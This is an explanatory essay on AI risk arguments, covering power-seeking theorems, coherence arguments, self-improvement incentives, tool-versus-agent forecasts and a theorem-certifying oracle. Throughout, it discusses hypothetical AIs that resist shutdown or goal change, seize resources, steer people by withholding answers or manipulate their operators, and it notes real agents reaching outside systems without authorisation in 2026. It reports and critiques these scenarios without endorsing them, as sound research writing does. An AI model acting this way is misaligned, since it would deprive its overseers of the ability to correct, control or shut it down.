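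If an agent can end up either off or in one of two other places, all with different rewards, staying on is best in four of the six possible arrangements of rewards. With 1,000 places besides "off", being off would be best in one arrangement out of 1,001. Turner and colleagues proved a general version for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. When one set of final states contains a copy of another, at least as many arrangements of rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best not to die immediately, although most of them are very different from the game's real score.

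They also defined power, as the average reward an agent could obtain across many possible goals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here V\* is the most reward the agent can get starting from state *s*, with each step's reward counting γ times as much as the previous step's. R(*s*) is the reward for *s*, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over goals, and the fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step. Suppose rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. A state the agent can't leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

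The theorems are about optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. Real trained systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends some of the results to nearly optimal policies. Turner and colleagues also gave an example in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions, even for optimal policies.

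A larger gap is that "most" counts every arrangement of the rewards equally, whereas developers choose rewards for a reason. Most arrangements of the letters in "vaccine" aren't words, but we can infer very little from this about how often people misspell it. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers try to specify good rewards, but thought it might be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorems also don't show that a powerful agent would take power away from people. The same reasoning applies to harmless behavior. An optimal robot will tend not to smash a vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves it with fewer options.

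The theorems make the off-switch argument more precise, but they don't show that any particular AI will resist shutdown. They are most useful for answering the objection that expecting an AI to avoid shutdown requires imagining it as human, because the agents in the proofs have no human traits.

### Must a capable system have consistent goals?

The AI in the off-switch example scores each option by its expected effect on one goal. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives one reason to expect capable systems to work this way. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, a third city to San Francisco, and Berkeley to the third city could pay for taxis around this circle forever. Any consistent ranking of the cities would save them the money. A family of theorems extends the idea to decisions under uncertainty, and Yudkowsky concluded that agents that avoid defeating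 themselves in such ways will look as if they are maximising expected utility (the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, added up).

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that we can infer almost nothing from this about how an agent will behave, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that twitches forever maximises a function that gives a point for each twitch, but it isn't trying to achieve anything that power would help with. Richard Ngo, another researcher, agreed and also argued that power is mainly useful for large goals. For example, an AI whose only goal is to summarise one document in the next ten seconds would gain little from controlling a factory.

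Grace (2021) replied to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that such a force could still matter even if it guarantees nothing. A traveller who notices the taxi bills and would rather keep the money has a reason to make their preferences consistent. An AI that already cares about some outcomes and can change itself might likewise become more consistent over time. The twitching robot is under no such pressure, so the reply works only for systems that start with something like a goal.

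Grace also found gaps in the basic case for catastrophe. She imagined a household robot that follows a huge number of rules such as "if you are in the hallway, go north". It might tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to make the house tidy, and none of its rules would lead it to make itself more consistent. Such a robot can fail when its rules don't cover a situation, such as someone standing in the hallway. The more varied its surroundings, the more rules its designers have to write, and the more tempting it becomes to let the robot plan instead. But it may only have to plan a little, and many kinds of system fall between a list of rules and an AI that takes every opportunity to advance its goal.

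People in AI safety often write that, according to certain theorems, an agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a strategy when a better one is available. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) argued that no theorem proves this.

Much of the dispute concerns completeness, the assumption that for any two options an agent either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. Suppose Maya can't choose between a job in music and a job in law, and still can't choose when the law firm offers another £500. Her preferences are incomplete, because if the two jobs had been exactly equal for her, the extra £500 would have made her prefer the law job. She might swap the better law offer for the music job and then the music job for the original law offer, which would leave her £500 worse off. But she can avoid this without becoming a utility maximiser,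 by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down.

One commenter replied that Thornley had chosen too strict a definition of a coherence theorem. In Yudkowsky's looser version, we can view an agent as having a certain kind of consistency if it isn't harming its own interests in a certain way. Another commenter thought Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness.

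These objections weaken the claim that intelligence alone makes a system a single-minded planner. They weaken the off-switch calculation less, because it requires only that the AI prefers success to failure and notices that a shutdown would prevent success. People make this kind of comparison every day, even though their preferences are far from consistent. But to predict that an AI would resist every shutdown and seize every useful resource, we'd have to assume it is much more consistent than most people.

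### How far the incentives reach

Even a perfectly consistent planner might have weaker reasons to seek power than Bostrom supposed. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) used decision theory to ask what rational agents would tend to choose if their desires were random. The biases he found include one towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards preserving one's desires.

A small example shows how a bias of the first kind can arise. An AI must choose between outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, and a coin flip between C and D, and it values each outcome at a random number between 0 and 1. The coin flip is best about 29% of the time, and each of the certain options about 35%. The flip is best less often because its value is the average of two numbers, and an average is less likely to be very high than a single number. Disabling an off-switch also leaves less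 to chance, so this kind of bias gives the off-switch argument some support. But the difference between 29% and 35% is far too small to support the prediction that almost any AI would disable its off-switch.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, challenged the idea that a rational agent will protect its goal from change. Suppose the vaccine AI drops its goal on Tuesday. It doesn't fail to do what its goal requires, because from then on it no longer has that goal. The change therefore doesn't violate instrumental rationality. This is compatible with Gallow's result, since an agent can lean towards preserving its desires even if changing them wouldn't be irrational.

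According to a reply that Southan quoted, people will probably build AIs that judge the future by the values the AIs have now. In symbols, such an AI maximises E[Σ V₀(*s*ₜ)], where *s*ₜ is the state of the world at each future time *t* and V₀(*s*ₜ) is the value the AI gives that state now. On Monday, the vaccine AI would therefore count Tuesday's change of goal as a loss and have a reason to prevent it. Humans are roughly like this, and according to the reply, current AIs are a bit like it too. If the reply is right, it makes little practical difference whether rationality requires the AI to protect its goal.

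Another difficulty is that the argument relies on "promoting" a goal. Sharadin (2024) argued in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's version needs an account of what this means, and that neither of the main accounts supports his conclusion about the dangers of AI. The off-switch example uses a simple account, on which an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. This is clear enough when we stipulate that the chance of success rises from 80% to 100%, but much less clear when the goal is unspecified.

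Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne questioned the last step, arguing that an AI might want some power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, just as a state can seek power without destroying every competitor. The AI may also care a little about people. These are good reasons not to assume that extinction would follow, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't require extinction, since people could permanently lose power to AI systems that leave them alive. The comparison with states is also limited, because a state that spares its neighbours may be held back by their armies as well as by its concern for them.

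### Coherent and erratic mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things at random. They gave models the same task many times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. The table illustrates this for a multiple-choice question with one right answer and three wrong ones, B, C and D. It uses squared error, which is 2 for a wrong answer. Hägele and colleagues use a different formula for their main results, but they found the same general pattern with squared error.

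| Answers over many attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Right 40% of the time, otherwise B | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| Right 40% of the time, otherwise B, C or D equally often | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their mistakes became. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were clearly more incoherent but about equally accurate. When asked the same question about being disconnected,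 Sonnet 4 responded differently nearly every time. An AI that had worked through the off-switch calculation and settled on a policy would presumably be more consistent.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall, and their mistakes were more coherent on easy questions but, in a noisy trend, less coherent on the hardest ones. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, which suggests that they learned the goal faster than they learned to follow a long path to it.

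Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Erratic behaviour would make a long plan harder to carry out. An AI that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete a 50-step plan only about 36% of the time, unless it can notice and repair its mistakes. In Hägele and colleagues' tests, averaging several attempts reduced variance roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. They pointed out that this is often impractical in the real world, because an agent usually can't undo its actions and start again.

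In the last row of the table, an AI that does its job properly 90% of the time and makes the same harmful choice the other 10% counts as 90% incoherent, even if the harmful choice serves a purpose. An AI with a high incoherence score could therefore still seek power occasionally and on purpose. This quirk of the measure doesn't explain why longer reasoning went with more incoherence, because accuracy fell on the questions that took longer, and lower accuracy by itself would tend to reduce the score.

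The tests also used tasks with clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believed that the models' training had not significantly rewarded the wrong thing. Carlsmith was worried about training that does. Hägele and colleagues expected that bias from a badly specified objective could become the main source of error as models become more capable, because the others would shrink. They therefore recommended more research on badly specified objectives and on models that exploit flaws in their rewards.

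The models in these tests date from 2025, and much more capable agents have since appeared. In 2026, several laboratories' agents reached real outside systems without authorisation. To tell whether such an agent was pursuing a goal or making a mistake, investigators would need to know what it was trying to do and whether it would repeat the action, including when the same goal required a different one.

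## Whether powerful systems will be strongly optimised agents

An erratic AI would struggle to carry out a long plan, so it matters how erratic a very powerful AI would be. Yudkowsky expected that whatever made the AI powerful would also have removed most of its inconsistencies. In a 2021 discussion with Ngo, he gave the example of someone who buys an item for five apples on Monday, sells it for two oranges on Tuesday and then swaps the oranges for four apples, ending up one apple short. If developers reward an AI for the number of apples it ends up with, training will tend to remove this habit, even if nobody notices it.

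Programmers have optimised chess engines for decades without turning them into agents that anyone worries about. Heavy optimisation and agency therefore need separate arguments.

### The optimisation thesis

As Yudkowsky and Bagiński state the thesis, an agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have gone through strong and general optimisation. Yudkowsky gave this a probability of 75%. Optimisation here means any process that keeps changing a system in ways that improve its results, such as natural selection in animals or training in neural networks.

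The makers of a powerful AI may have to optimise it heavily to make it powerful at all. If they don't, the AI may optimise itself once it can, since better thinking helps with almost any goal. Let *a* be the chance that the makers do it and *b* the chance that the AI does it if the makers haven't. The chance that the AI ends up highly optimised is then

*a* + (1 − *a*)*b*

| Makers optimise it (*a*) | Otherwise, it optimises itself (*b*) | Highly optimised |
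|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% | 75% |

Two probabilities of 50% give Yudkowsky's figure, but so do many other pairs. The value of *b* probably depends on why the makers avoided heavy optimisation. Cautious makers may also stop the AI from improving itself, as in the 60% row, but a crudely built AI has more to gain from improving itself, as in the 90% row. Anyone who wants a powerful AI that isn't highly optimised has to prevent both heavy optimisation by its makers and self-optimisation. Yudkowsky and Bagiński thought self-optimisation would be harder to prevent, because that takes more control over the AI's abilities or an AI more willing to accept correction.

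The thesis is hard to assess because "strong, general optimization" is vague. One reader of Yudkowsky and Bagiński couldn't tell whether "general" means pressure towards general ability or pressure on many traits at once. Another would have given the thesis a probability above 95% if it only means that nobody creates a powerful agent by luck. On that reading, though, even the supposed counterexample seems to confirm the thesis.

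### A known algorithm on a very large computer

Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes an AI that people build from algorithms they understand and that doesn't modify itself much. In one scenario, something like deep learning runs on Google's or Amazon's computers until it can solve protein folding and design nanotechnology, while people constantly monitor its processes and the problems it works on. Several alignment problems become much simpler in this scenario, including how to limit dangerous abilities and how to ensure that safety measures survive when the AI rewrites itself.

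The sceptical reader argued that known algorithms are already highly optimised. The standard method for finding the shortest route on a map, for example, is extremely efficient. Today's language models make the ambiguity worse. Their developers run known training algorithms on enormous computers, which resembles Yudkowsky's scenario, but training is a very strong optimisation process. People understand the procedure that adjusts the network much better than they understand what the finished network does. The scenario requires an AI whose thoughts people can monitor, so a language model fits it only partly.

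Developers who intend to build an AI that doesn't improve itself may not succeed. People can't rewire their own brains to do arithmetic better, so they invented calculators. An AI that can't edit its own code might likewise build something outside itself that thinks the way it would prefer to. The wider the gap between how it thinks and how it would like to think, the more closely its operators would have to watch for this, and they might still miss some cases.

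The builders would also give up any gains from self-improvement. If those gains are large, a less careful project will build a powerful system first. Arbital treats their size as unknown and gives this as one reason why MIRI did not restrict its research to such designs.

### Is self-modification a separate problem?

Christiano objected in the comments that there is no meaningful difference between an AI that modifies itself and AI systems that help design other AI systems. People already develop AI with powerful software, and he expected the software to improve until human help no longer made a difference. He argued that if builders can control this year's systems, using them to design next year's doesn't make next year's much harder to control. He added that if an AI rewrites itself against its builders' wishes, they had already lost control of it.

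He tried to reconstruct Yudkowsky's worry. AI systems might become very good at designing more capable AI while remaining poor at alignment research. Builders would then get powerful systems long before they knew how to control them. But this problem comes from the systems' uneven abilities, and it would arise even if the systems were harmless. Builders could refuse their help and develop AI more slowly, but they would then depend on the rest of the world doing the same.

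Yudkowsky accepted that this was the kind of scenario he had in mind. He expected AI systems to be no help with alignment, and gave the example of Eurisko, an early program that managed some self-improvement while its creator, Douglas Lenat, had to deal with every problem of control himself. He replied that the known-algorithm scenario matters if a rich organisation with a research lead could do without the kind of AI help that makes a system hard to understand and still finish first.

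Christiano agreed that AI might speed up alignment research less than capability research. Researchers can find out whether a new design is more capable by running it, but they may need a person to judge whether it is aligned, and people are slow and expensive. He thought this was a reason to expect less help with alignment, but not a reason to expect none. To see how much the difference matters, suppose ten years of work remain on each, and AI makes capability research ten times faster. If it makes alignment research five times faster, alignment is finished one year after capability. If it doesn't help alignment at all, alignment is finished nine years after.

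Christiano also conceded that a mistake could carry over through many quick generations of AI, and that self-modification would deserve separate attention if progress were extremely fast. An AI that a cautious project had created by accident might then overtake it. So the disagreement is largely about speed and how lopsided the help would be, and depends little on whether the AI is modifying itself.

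### Why an AI might not improve itself

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argued that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to, because a more capable successor would threaten them in the same way it would threaten people.

In his example, people train an AI by rewarding it for making paper clips, but it comes to value something slightly different, bending metal into the shape of a paper clip. If it trained a better AI with the same rewards, the new AI might discover that casting paper clips is more efficient and come to value casting. This would be a disaster for the original AI, because its successor would use up metal that it could have bent. The original AI can't simply copy its goal into the successor, because the goal is spread over billions of numbers that it doesn't know how to read.

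Exact copies would be safer, unless the AI's goal is "maximise the metal that *I* bend", because each copy would then be a rival. Faster hardware is less likely to change the AI's goals, but the AI might have to build a chip factory to get it, and people would probably notice.

Salib argues that whether an AI chooses not to improve itself depends on the order in which it becomes able to self-improve, to recognise the danger of doing so, and to align a successor.

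| Order of abilities | Result | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the danger, align | Improves for a while, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see the danger | Improves without a pause | High |
| See the danger, then the other two in either order | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, then the other two in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thought an AI would most likely see the danger first, then become able to improve itself, and learn to align a successor last. He put seeing the danger first because the other two abilities require it. He predicted that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs could decide.

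They may not get what they want, because developers can train a better model without asking the current one. An AI that expects this has less to lose by creating a successor. Suppose a successor with the right goal is worth 1 to the AI, one with the wrong goal is worth 0, and remaining unchanged is worth 0.3. The AI should then create a successor only if the chance of getting the goal right is above 30%. If its developers are about to replace it anyway, remaining unchanged might be worth only 0.05, and a 10% chance of success would be enough.

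Salib recognised that a race could push AIs into improving themselves even if none of them wanted to, much as it pushes human developers. He replied that AIs might cooperate more easily than people, citing work in algorithmic game theory. Such cooperation would hardly be reassuring, since AIs that can jointly resist being improved might also resist other things their developers want.

If Salib is right, *b* falls and *a* stays the same. Cutting *b* from 50% to 20% lowers the chance of a highly optimised AI from 75% to 60%, which still leaves the thesis more likely than not. His argument also assumes an AI that cares consistently about its goal and plans to protect it. An AI too erratic to do that wouldn't have this reason to hold back.

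### Why agents might replace tools

People may turn tools into agents even if no AI tries to become an agent. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern, argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools and will outcompete them commercially.

The commercial argument is that people are slow. If human approval takes up a share *h* of the time a job needs, and AI makes the rest of the job *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

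1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

times faster. However large *s* gets, this never exceeds 1/*h*. A firm that trades shares by computer and spends half its reaction time waiting for a person can therefore at most double its speed. Its competitors will be tempted to remove the person.

Human supervision may also stop improving the results. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they mostly chose among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game.

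The argument about intelligence is less obvious. A system learns faster if it can choose what to look at next. Suppose you have to find a number between 1 and 1,000 by asking whether it is greater than some other number. Ten questions are enough if you can choose each one after hearing the last answer, but you need 999 to be sure if you have to write them all down in advance. Gwern gives many real examples, such as medical trials that stop early when the result is clear and neural networks that learn which parts of an input to focus on.

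Gwern adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when not to act. This argument is nearly true by definition, but it compares the best possible systems and leaves out how hard each is to build or control.

Gwern also uses the word "action" broadly. It includes a network choosing which part of a photograph to examine, which doesn't give the network a model of its own off-switch. The examples about learning show that good thinking involves choices, but not that it requires acting in the outside world. The commercial argument does lead to agents that act in the outside world, because customers want the journey or the profit itself rather than advice about it.

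A writer on the Alignment Forum reached a similar conclusion by considering how developers select AI systems. If developers keep choosing systems that learn quickly and score well in many environments, they will eventually get agents, because gathering knowledge, money and other resources is a good first step towards almost any difficult goal. To get a powerful system that isn't an agent, they would have to do something clever and costly.

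The writer compared agents to cars. Conveyor belts could also move goods, but for most journeys it is cheaper to build a machine that moves itself. A person supervising a powerful AI agent would be unable to contribute, much as a passenger's muscles are useless in a powerful car. If people try to keep up by using better AI tools, the agents can use those tools too. The writer acknowledged that the theory was an early version and far from proven, and that whether agents are cheaper is a contingent fact about our world.

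### Does solving hard problems take planning?

In the 2021 discussion, Ngo suggested that developers could build AIs that understand the world much better than people do but are much less agentic. Evolution rewarded humans for surviving and competing with each other, but an AI trained mainly to answer questions might never acquire the habits that people use to pursue goals. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could already do some reasoning without being very agentic.

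Yudkowsky replied that a system trained to drive red cars very well would also be able to drive blue ones, because the two skills are nearly identical. He thinks the skills needed to solve hard scientific problems and to take over the world overlap about as much. Humans evolved to make stone tools and outwit each other, and the same brains later built nuclear power stations, although evolution never selected for building them.

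Ngo then described a planner that only solves hypothetical problems. Given a situation and a goal, it outputs a plan, but it isn't trying to achieve anything in its actual situation. Yudkowsky agreed that this made sense and might be somewhat safer. But if someone gives the planner the real world as its hypothetical situation, it produces plans for the real world without any internal change. A plan that would kill its operators in the hypothetical situation might also kill them in reality. He thought the danger came from the search for plans that work, and *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* similarly attributes it to the difficulty of the search rather than to the AI that makes the decisions.

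Ngo replied that how a system searches might still matter for AIs only somewhat beyond human ability. Training might produce a system that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that 1% is far too much if the system is designing nanotechnology and uses that effort to work out how to kill its operators.

Yudkowsky and Ngo came closer to agreeing about particular tasks. Yudkowsky thought that a system might prove a famous theorem by combining a huge number of shallow patterns with a deep search, and never learn to think about anything else. He also described how the same approach might produce an AI that designs nanotechnology without ever understanding people. He didn't expect this, but thought it was one of the more plausible ways to get lucky. Ngo agreed that for extremely advanced systems we can say little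 about how they do their work and have to reason from the work itself.

The remaining question was whether an AI can have only a little planning ability. Ngo imagined an AI scientist that works brilliantly for hours or days but loses track of what it is doing over a week, because nobody trained it to remember for that long. Yudkowsky thought such a limit was useful but unreliable. He pointed to a language model that was trained on passages of a few hundred tokens but went on to handle about ten times as many. He also thought the amount of planning mattered less than having the ability at all. He compared this to asking the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine, which is almost as demanding as asking for a hundred million because either requires modern biology first.

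Yudkowsky thought that people who don't know what two skills have in common will overestimate how easily one can exist without the other. Ngo thought that people who don't know how abilities work tend to make the opposite mistake and lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that any creature able to see could also hear.

A LessWrong commenter illustrated the same difficulty with a list of tasks. Training an AI to win at chess doesn't produce a dangerous agent, training one to plan the conquest of the galaxy probably would, and curing cancer and solving the alignment problem are somewhere in between. The argument about hard problems has the same form for every task on the list, so it isn't enough to determine where the danger starts. Yudkowsky's partial answer to Ngo was that much depends on whether the system can learn new domains,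 as people can but chess engines can't.

### Services instead of agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described how AI could become superhuman at everything as a growing collection of services rather than as one mind. These services translate, design, diagnose and write software. Some develop new services, so the collection can eventually handle any task people want done. He called this comprehensive AI services. Some of the services may be agents, such as a driverless car, but agents are products of the system and don't drive its progress.

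Drexler argues that AI research consists of tasks that specialised tools can automate, so AI could speed up its own development without an agent that rewrites its own code. Such an agent would become easier to build as the technology improved, but by then people would already have superhuman services for everything it could offer.

Drexler also separated learning from competence. A person learns a skill and uses it with the same brain, but a developer can train a system in one place and release a finished product that does only its job. Strong optimisation may then make the product safer, because optimising it for a bounded task also constrains what it does. Translation is one of his examples of a service that could be both superhuman and safe. The task stays bounded even if the system needs to know a great deal about the world to choose the right word.

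If this is right, the optimisation thesis could be true but much less worrying. The apple trader example shows that optimisation removes waste, and for a translator, plotting against its users would be waste. Yudkowsky's red cars example suggests that a system might gain the ability to plot anyway if its task is hard enough. Translation is a more favourable example for Drexler than running a company, because people can describe a translator's job without mentioning any effect on the world.

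Drexler thought that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. This seems to contradict Gwern, but how much reason they have depends on how fast the rest of the work is. Suppose a company takes a year over each big project and its directors spend one week of that choosing what to do. Replacing the directors would save about 2% of the time. If AI then makes the other 51 weeks of work fifty times faster, the directors' week becomes about half of the total. So a company may be happy to leave its directors in charge for years and then find that they are its main delay.

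Drexler did not claim that services would be safe in general. They could help people with bad intentions and make it easier to build dangerous agents. He also wanted more research on how to keep a system of services from starting to behave like an agent.

### How the tool forecast has fared

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* predicted the opposite.

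By 2023, chatbots had made it possible to compare the two views with real systems. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum thought both sides had been fairly wrong. A single language model could do far more kinds of work than people who expected tools had imagined, but it was far less agentic than their opponents had expected such a general system to be. This surprised the contributor, who had assumed that so much general ability would require agency.

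*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, a LessWrong discussion from the same year, was more favourable to Gwern. One commenter credited Karnofsky with foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but noted that people were rushing to turn the new models into agents because there was so much money in it. Another recalled a MIRI researcher's 2017 story about how hard it is to get an AI to fill a cauldron without flooding the room. This commenter thought a robot running a good language model would simply fill the cauldron and stop. If so, early agents are easier to instruct than theorists had feared, though the commenter still took power-seeking and deception seriously.

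A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion said they would consider themselves very wrong if, after five more years, the most general systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to learn as they went along or to carry out long series of actions without people. Only three of those years have passed, but the part about long series of actions already looks settled in the participant's favour. Developers now train language models by rewarding them for completing tasks with many steps, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests, and companies sell these models as agents. Even the sceptical reviewers of Google's operating-system experiment accepted that agents can work almost alone for long stretches on some tasks.

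Karnofsky was therefore right that very general tools would come first, and Gwern was right that people would turn them into agents. As Karnofsky's pseudocode suggests, a short program is enough to turn a chatbot into a crude agent. But getting agents to work well on long tasks took further training, which fits Ngo's view that systems can be more or less skilled at acting over long periods.

Yudkowsky's claim about planning is harder to judge. In 2021 he suspected that making models like GPT-3 larger would not be enough to produce true AGI, because they weren't agentic. Developers then added training that makes models more agentic, so nobody knows how far the pure predictors would have got. He did tell Ngo he was surprised by how much AI abilities had grown without self-improvement, which he had emphasised in a 2008 debate. He thought he had perhaps missed something there.

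The evaluation organisation METR measures something close to what Ngo had in mind. A model's task horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest horizons have grown from minutes in 2023 to many hours in 2026. These gains don't rule out an AI scientist that loses track of its goal after a week.

Succeeding half the time is a low standard. If an agent with a horizon of *H* is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*H*). The table applies this formula to a horizon of eight hours.

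| Required chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2.6 hours |
| 99% | 7 minutes |

Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the formula is only a rough guide. The estimates also become unreliable once a model can do nearly everything in the test set, as the strongest models can. The tests mostly use well-defined tasks that a program can score, which leaves out much of what a manager or a scientist does. And because people choose the tasks, a long horizon shows that a model can pursue an assigned goal for many hours, but doesn't show that it has a goal of its own.

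## The open problem of a limited AI that would still be relevant

Developers who distrust capable agents could deliberately build something weaker, but it is an open problem whether anything weaker could still settle the larger dilemma. Arbital challenges readers to describe a task that would make great progress on the dilemma if an AI carried it out correctly. The task may be purely mental or involve acting in the world, but a limited AI must be able to do it in one of three ways.

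| Route | What the task must be like | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| An easily specified goal | A utility function can pick out the desired end state exceptionally easily | Someone has a trustworthy way to build low-impact AI |
| A known algorithm | An AI that runs on known algorithms and doesn't improve itself seems exceptionally well suited to it | Someone has a trustworthy way to build such an AI |
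| Few options | The AI has so few kinds of options that people can survey them all | Those options include a trustworthy solution that people couldn't find otherwise |

The first two routes each depend on solving another unsolved problem. "Paint this car pink" is easier to specify than "make people happy", but an AI with that goal might still seize a paint factory to make sure the car gets painted. The first route therefore also needs low impact, which means doing the task with as few side effects as possible. The second route avoids the problem of keeping an AI safe while it rewrites itself, but it requires a way to build a powerful AI that doesn't rewrite itself.

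The third route requires a problem whose options people can survey but whose solution they can't find. A combination lock with forty digits shows that these requirements are compatible. Everyone knows that each number either opens the lock or doesn't, so nothing an AI enters will surprise them, but they could never find the right number by trying them all. To take this route, someone has to find a problem of this kind whose answer would resolve the larger dilemma.

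### The oracle that only certifies theorems

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* explores the third route in an unfinished dialogue. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, because it sounds much safer than one that acts. Bob wants to know how much safer it would be and how she would use it.

Bob points out that an AI able to build its own nanotechnology could protect people from other AIs, at least for a while. An oracle could do the same if people asked it how to build the nanotechnology, but then they might as well have built the AI that does it itself. Alice responds by restricting the oracle further.

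| Alice's proposal | Possible use | Bob's objection |
|---|---|---|
| It answers any question | Asking how to build nanotechnology | It is no easier to make safe than an AI that acts |
| It answers in a few bits | Asking which of two policies would better end the danger from AI | It could choose the policy that leads to a hostile AI |
| It submits proofs of theorems that people have chosen, and they see only a 1 or a 0 | Learning whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof | It does nothing about the larger dilemma |
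| It also suggests theorems | Getting the outline of a new AI design | It could hide a trap in the design |

Bob admits that only the third version might be safe. The oracle looks for a proof in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms for nearly all ordinary mathematics. A simple program checks the proof, prints 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, and discards the proof before anyone can read it. Unless the oracle can break the checker, it can't get a 1 for a statement that has no proof. All it can still do is withhold a proof, so people can trust a 1 but learn little from a 0.

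This freedom matters more if people ask many questions. A commenter on the page noted that the oracle is roughly equivalent to a good SAT solver, a program that finds a string of zeros and ones that meets certain conditions. People could work out a whole string by asking whether some solution starts with 1, then whether one starts with 11, and so on. The commenter accepted that an oracle could cause trouble if it sometimes declined to answer.

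Suppose the only solutions are 011 and 101. If the oracle proves that a solution starts with 1, people will end up with 101. If it withholds that proof, they will ask about 0 instead and end up with 011. When the solutions are strings that describe machines, and there are millions of them, an oracle could steer people towards the machine it prefers by withholding proofs. People could prevent this by asking only about the first solution in numerical order, because the oracle could then stop them from finding that solution but couldn't lead them to a different one.

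Alice also suggests that the oracle could advance mathematics by more than people could manage in two hundred years. Bob replies that if MIRI had always had one, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's own field would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month. His reason is that MIRI's researchers spend most of their time working out what to prove. Bob is describing one institute around 2015, and researchers who already know which theorems they need would gain more.

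The SAT comparison also suggests more uses than Bob allows for. A strong enough solver could design circuits to a specification, or break much of the encryption that banks and governments rely on. But better circuits wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, and breaking encryption might make things worse.

### Why people can't just build oracles

An oracle wouldn't have to rescue anybody if people never built any other kind of advanced AI. Arbital rejects the plan of building only oracles because humanity can't coordinate well enough to choose a single kind of AI for the indefinite future. An oracle also has no obvious use that would prevent people from building other kinds.

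Suppose twenty developers promise to build only oracles, and each has a 1% chance per year of breaking the promise. The chance that all of them keep it for ten years is about 13% (0.99²⁰⁰). A government could improve these odds by inspecting the developers and punishing any that cheat. But a government able to do that everywhere could also ban dangerous AI, and the ban would be what kept people safe. The plan to build only oracles therefore assumes that developers can be coordinated, and the larger dilemma was hard because that coordination was missing.

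Coordination comes in degrees, and a ban might be easier to accept if companies had a safe product to sell. This argument supports a medical question-answerer better than a machine that certifies theorems, which would have far fewer customers.

### How much use is safety worth?

Bob's question about how much safer the oracle is has a simple mathematical form. Let *s* be the chance that a system is safe, *d* the chance that a safe system settles the larger dilemma, and *b* the chance of a good outcome if nothing settles it. If an unsafe system always means failure, the chance of a good outcome is

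*s*(*d* + (1 − *d*)*b*)

Suppose an AI that acts in the world has a 20% chance of being safe and, if safe, an 80% chance of settling the dilemma. Suppose also that the oracle has a 90% chance of being safe but, if safe, only a 1% chance of settling it. The formula gives 0.16 + 0.04*b* for the acting AI and 0.009 + 0.891*b* for the oracle, so the acting AI is better only if *b* is below about 18%.

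So the choice depends on how well things would go by default. Somebody who thinks humanity is almost certain to fail should gamble on the acting AI. But if they put the default chance of success at 50%, they should much prefer the oracle, which gives a 45% chance of a good outcome compared with 18% for the acting AI.

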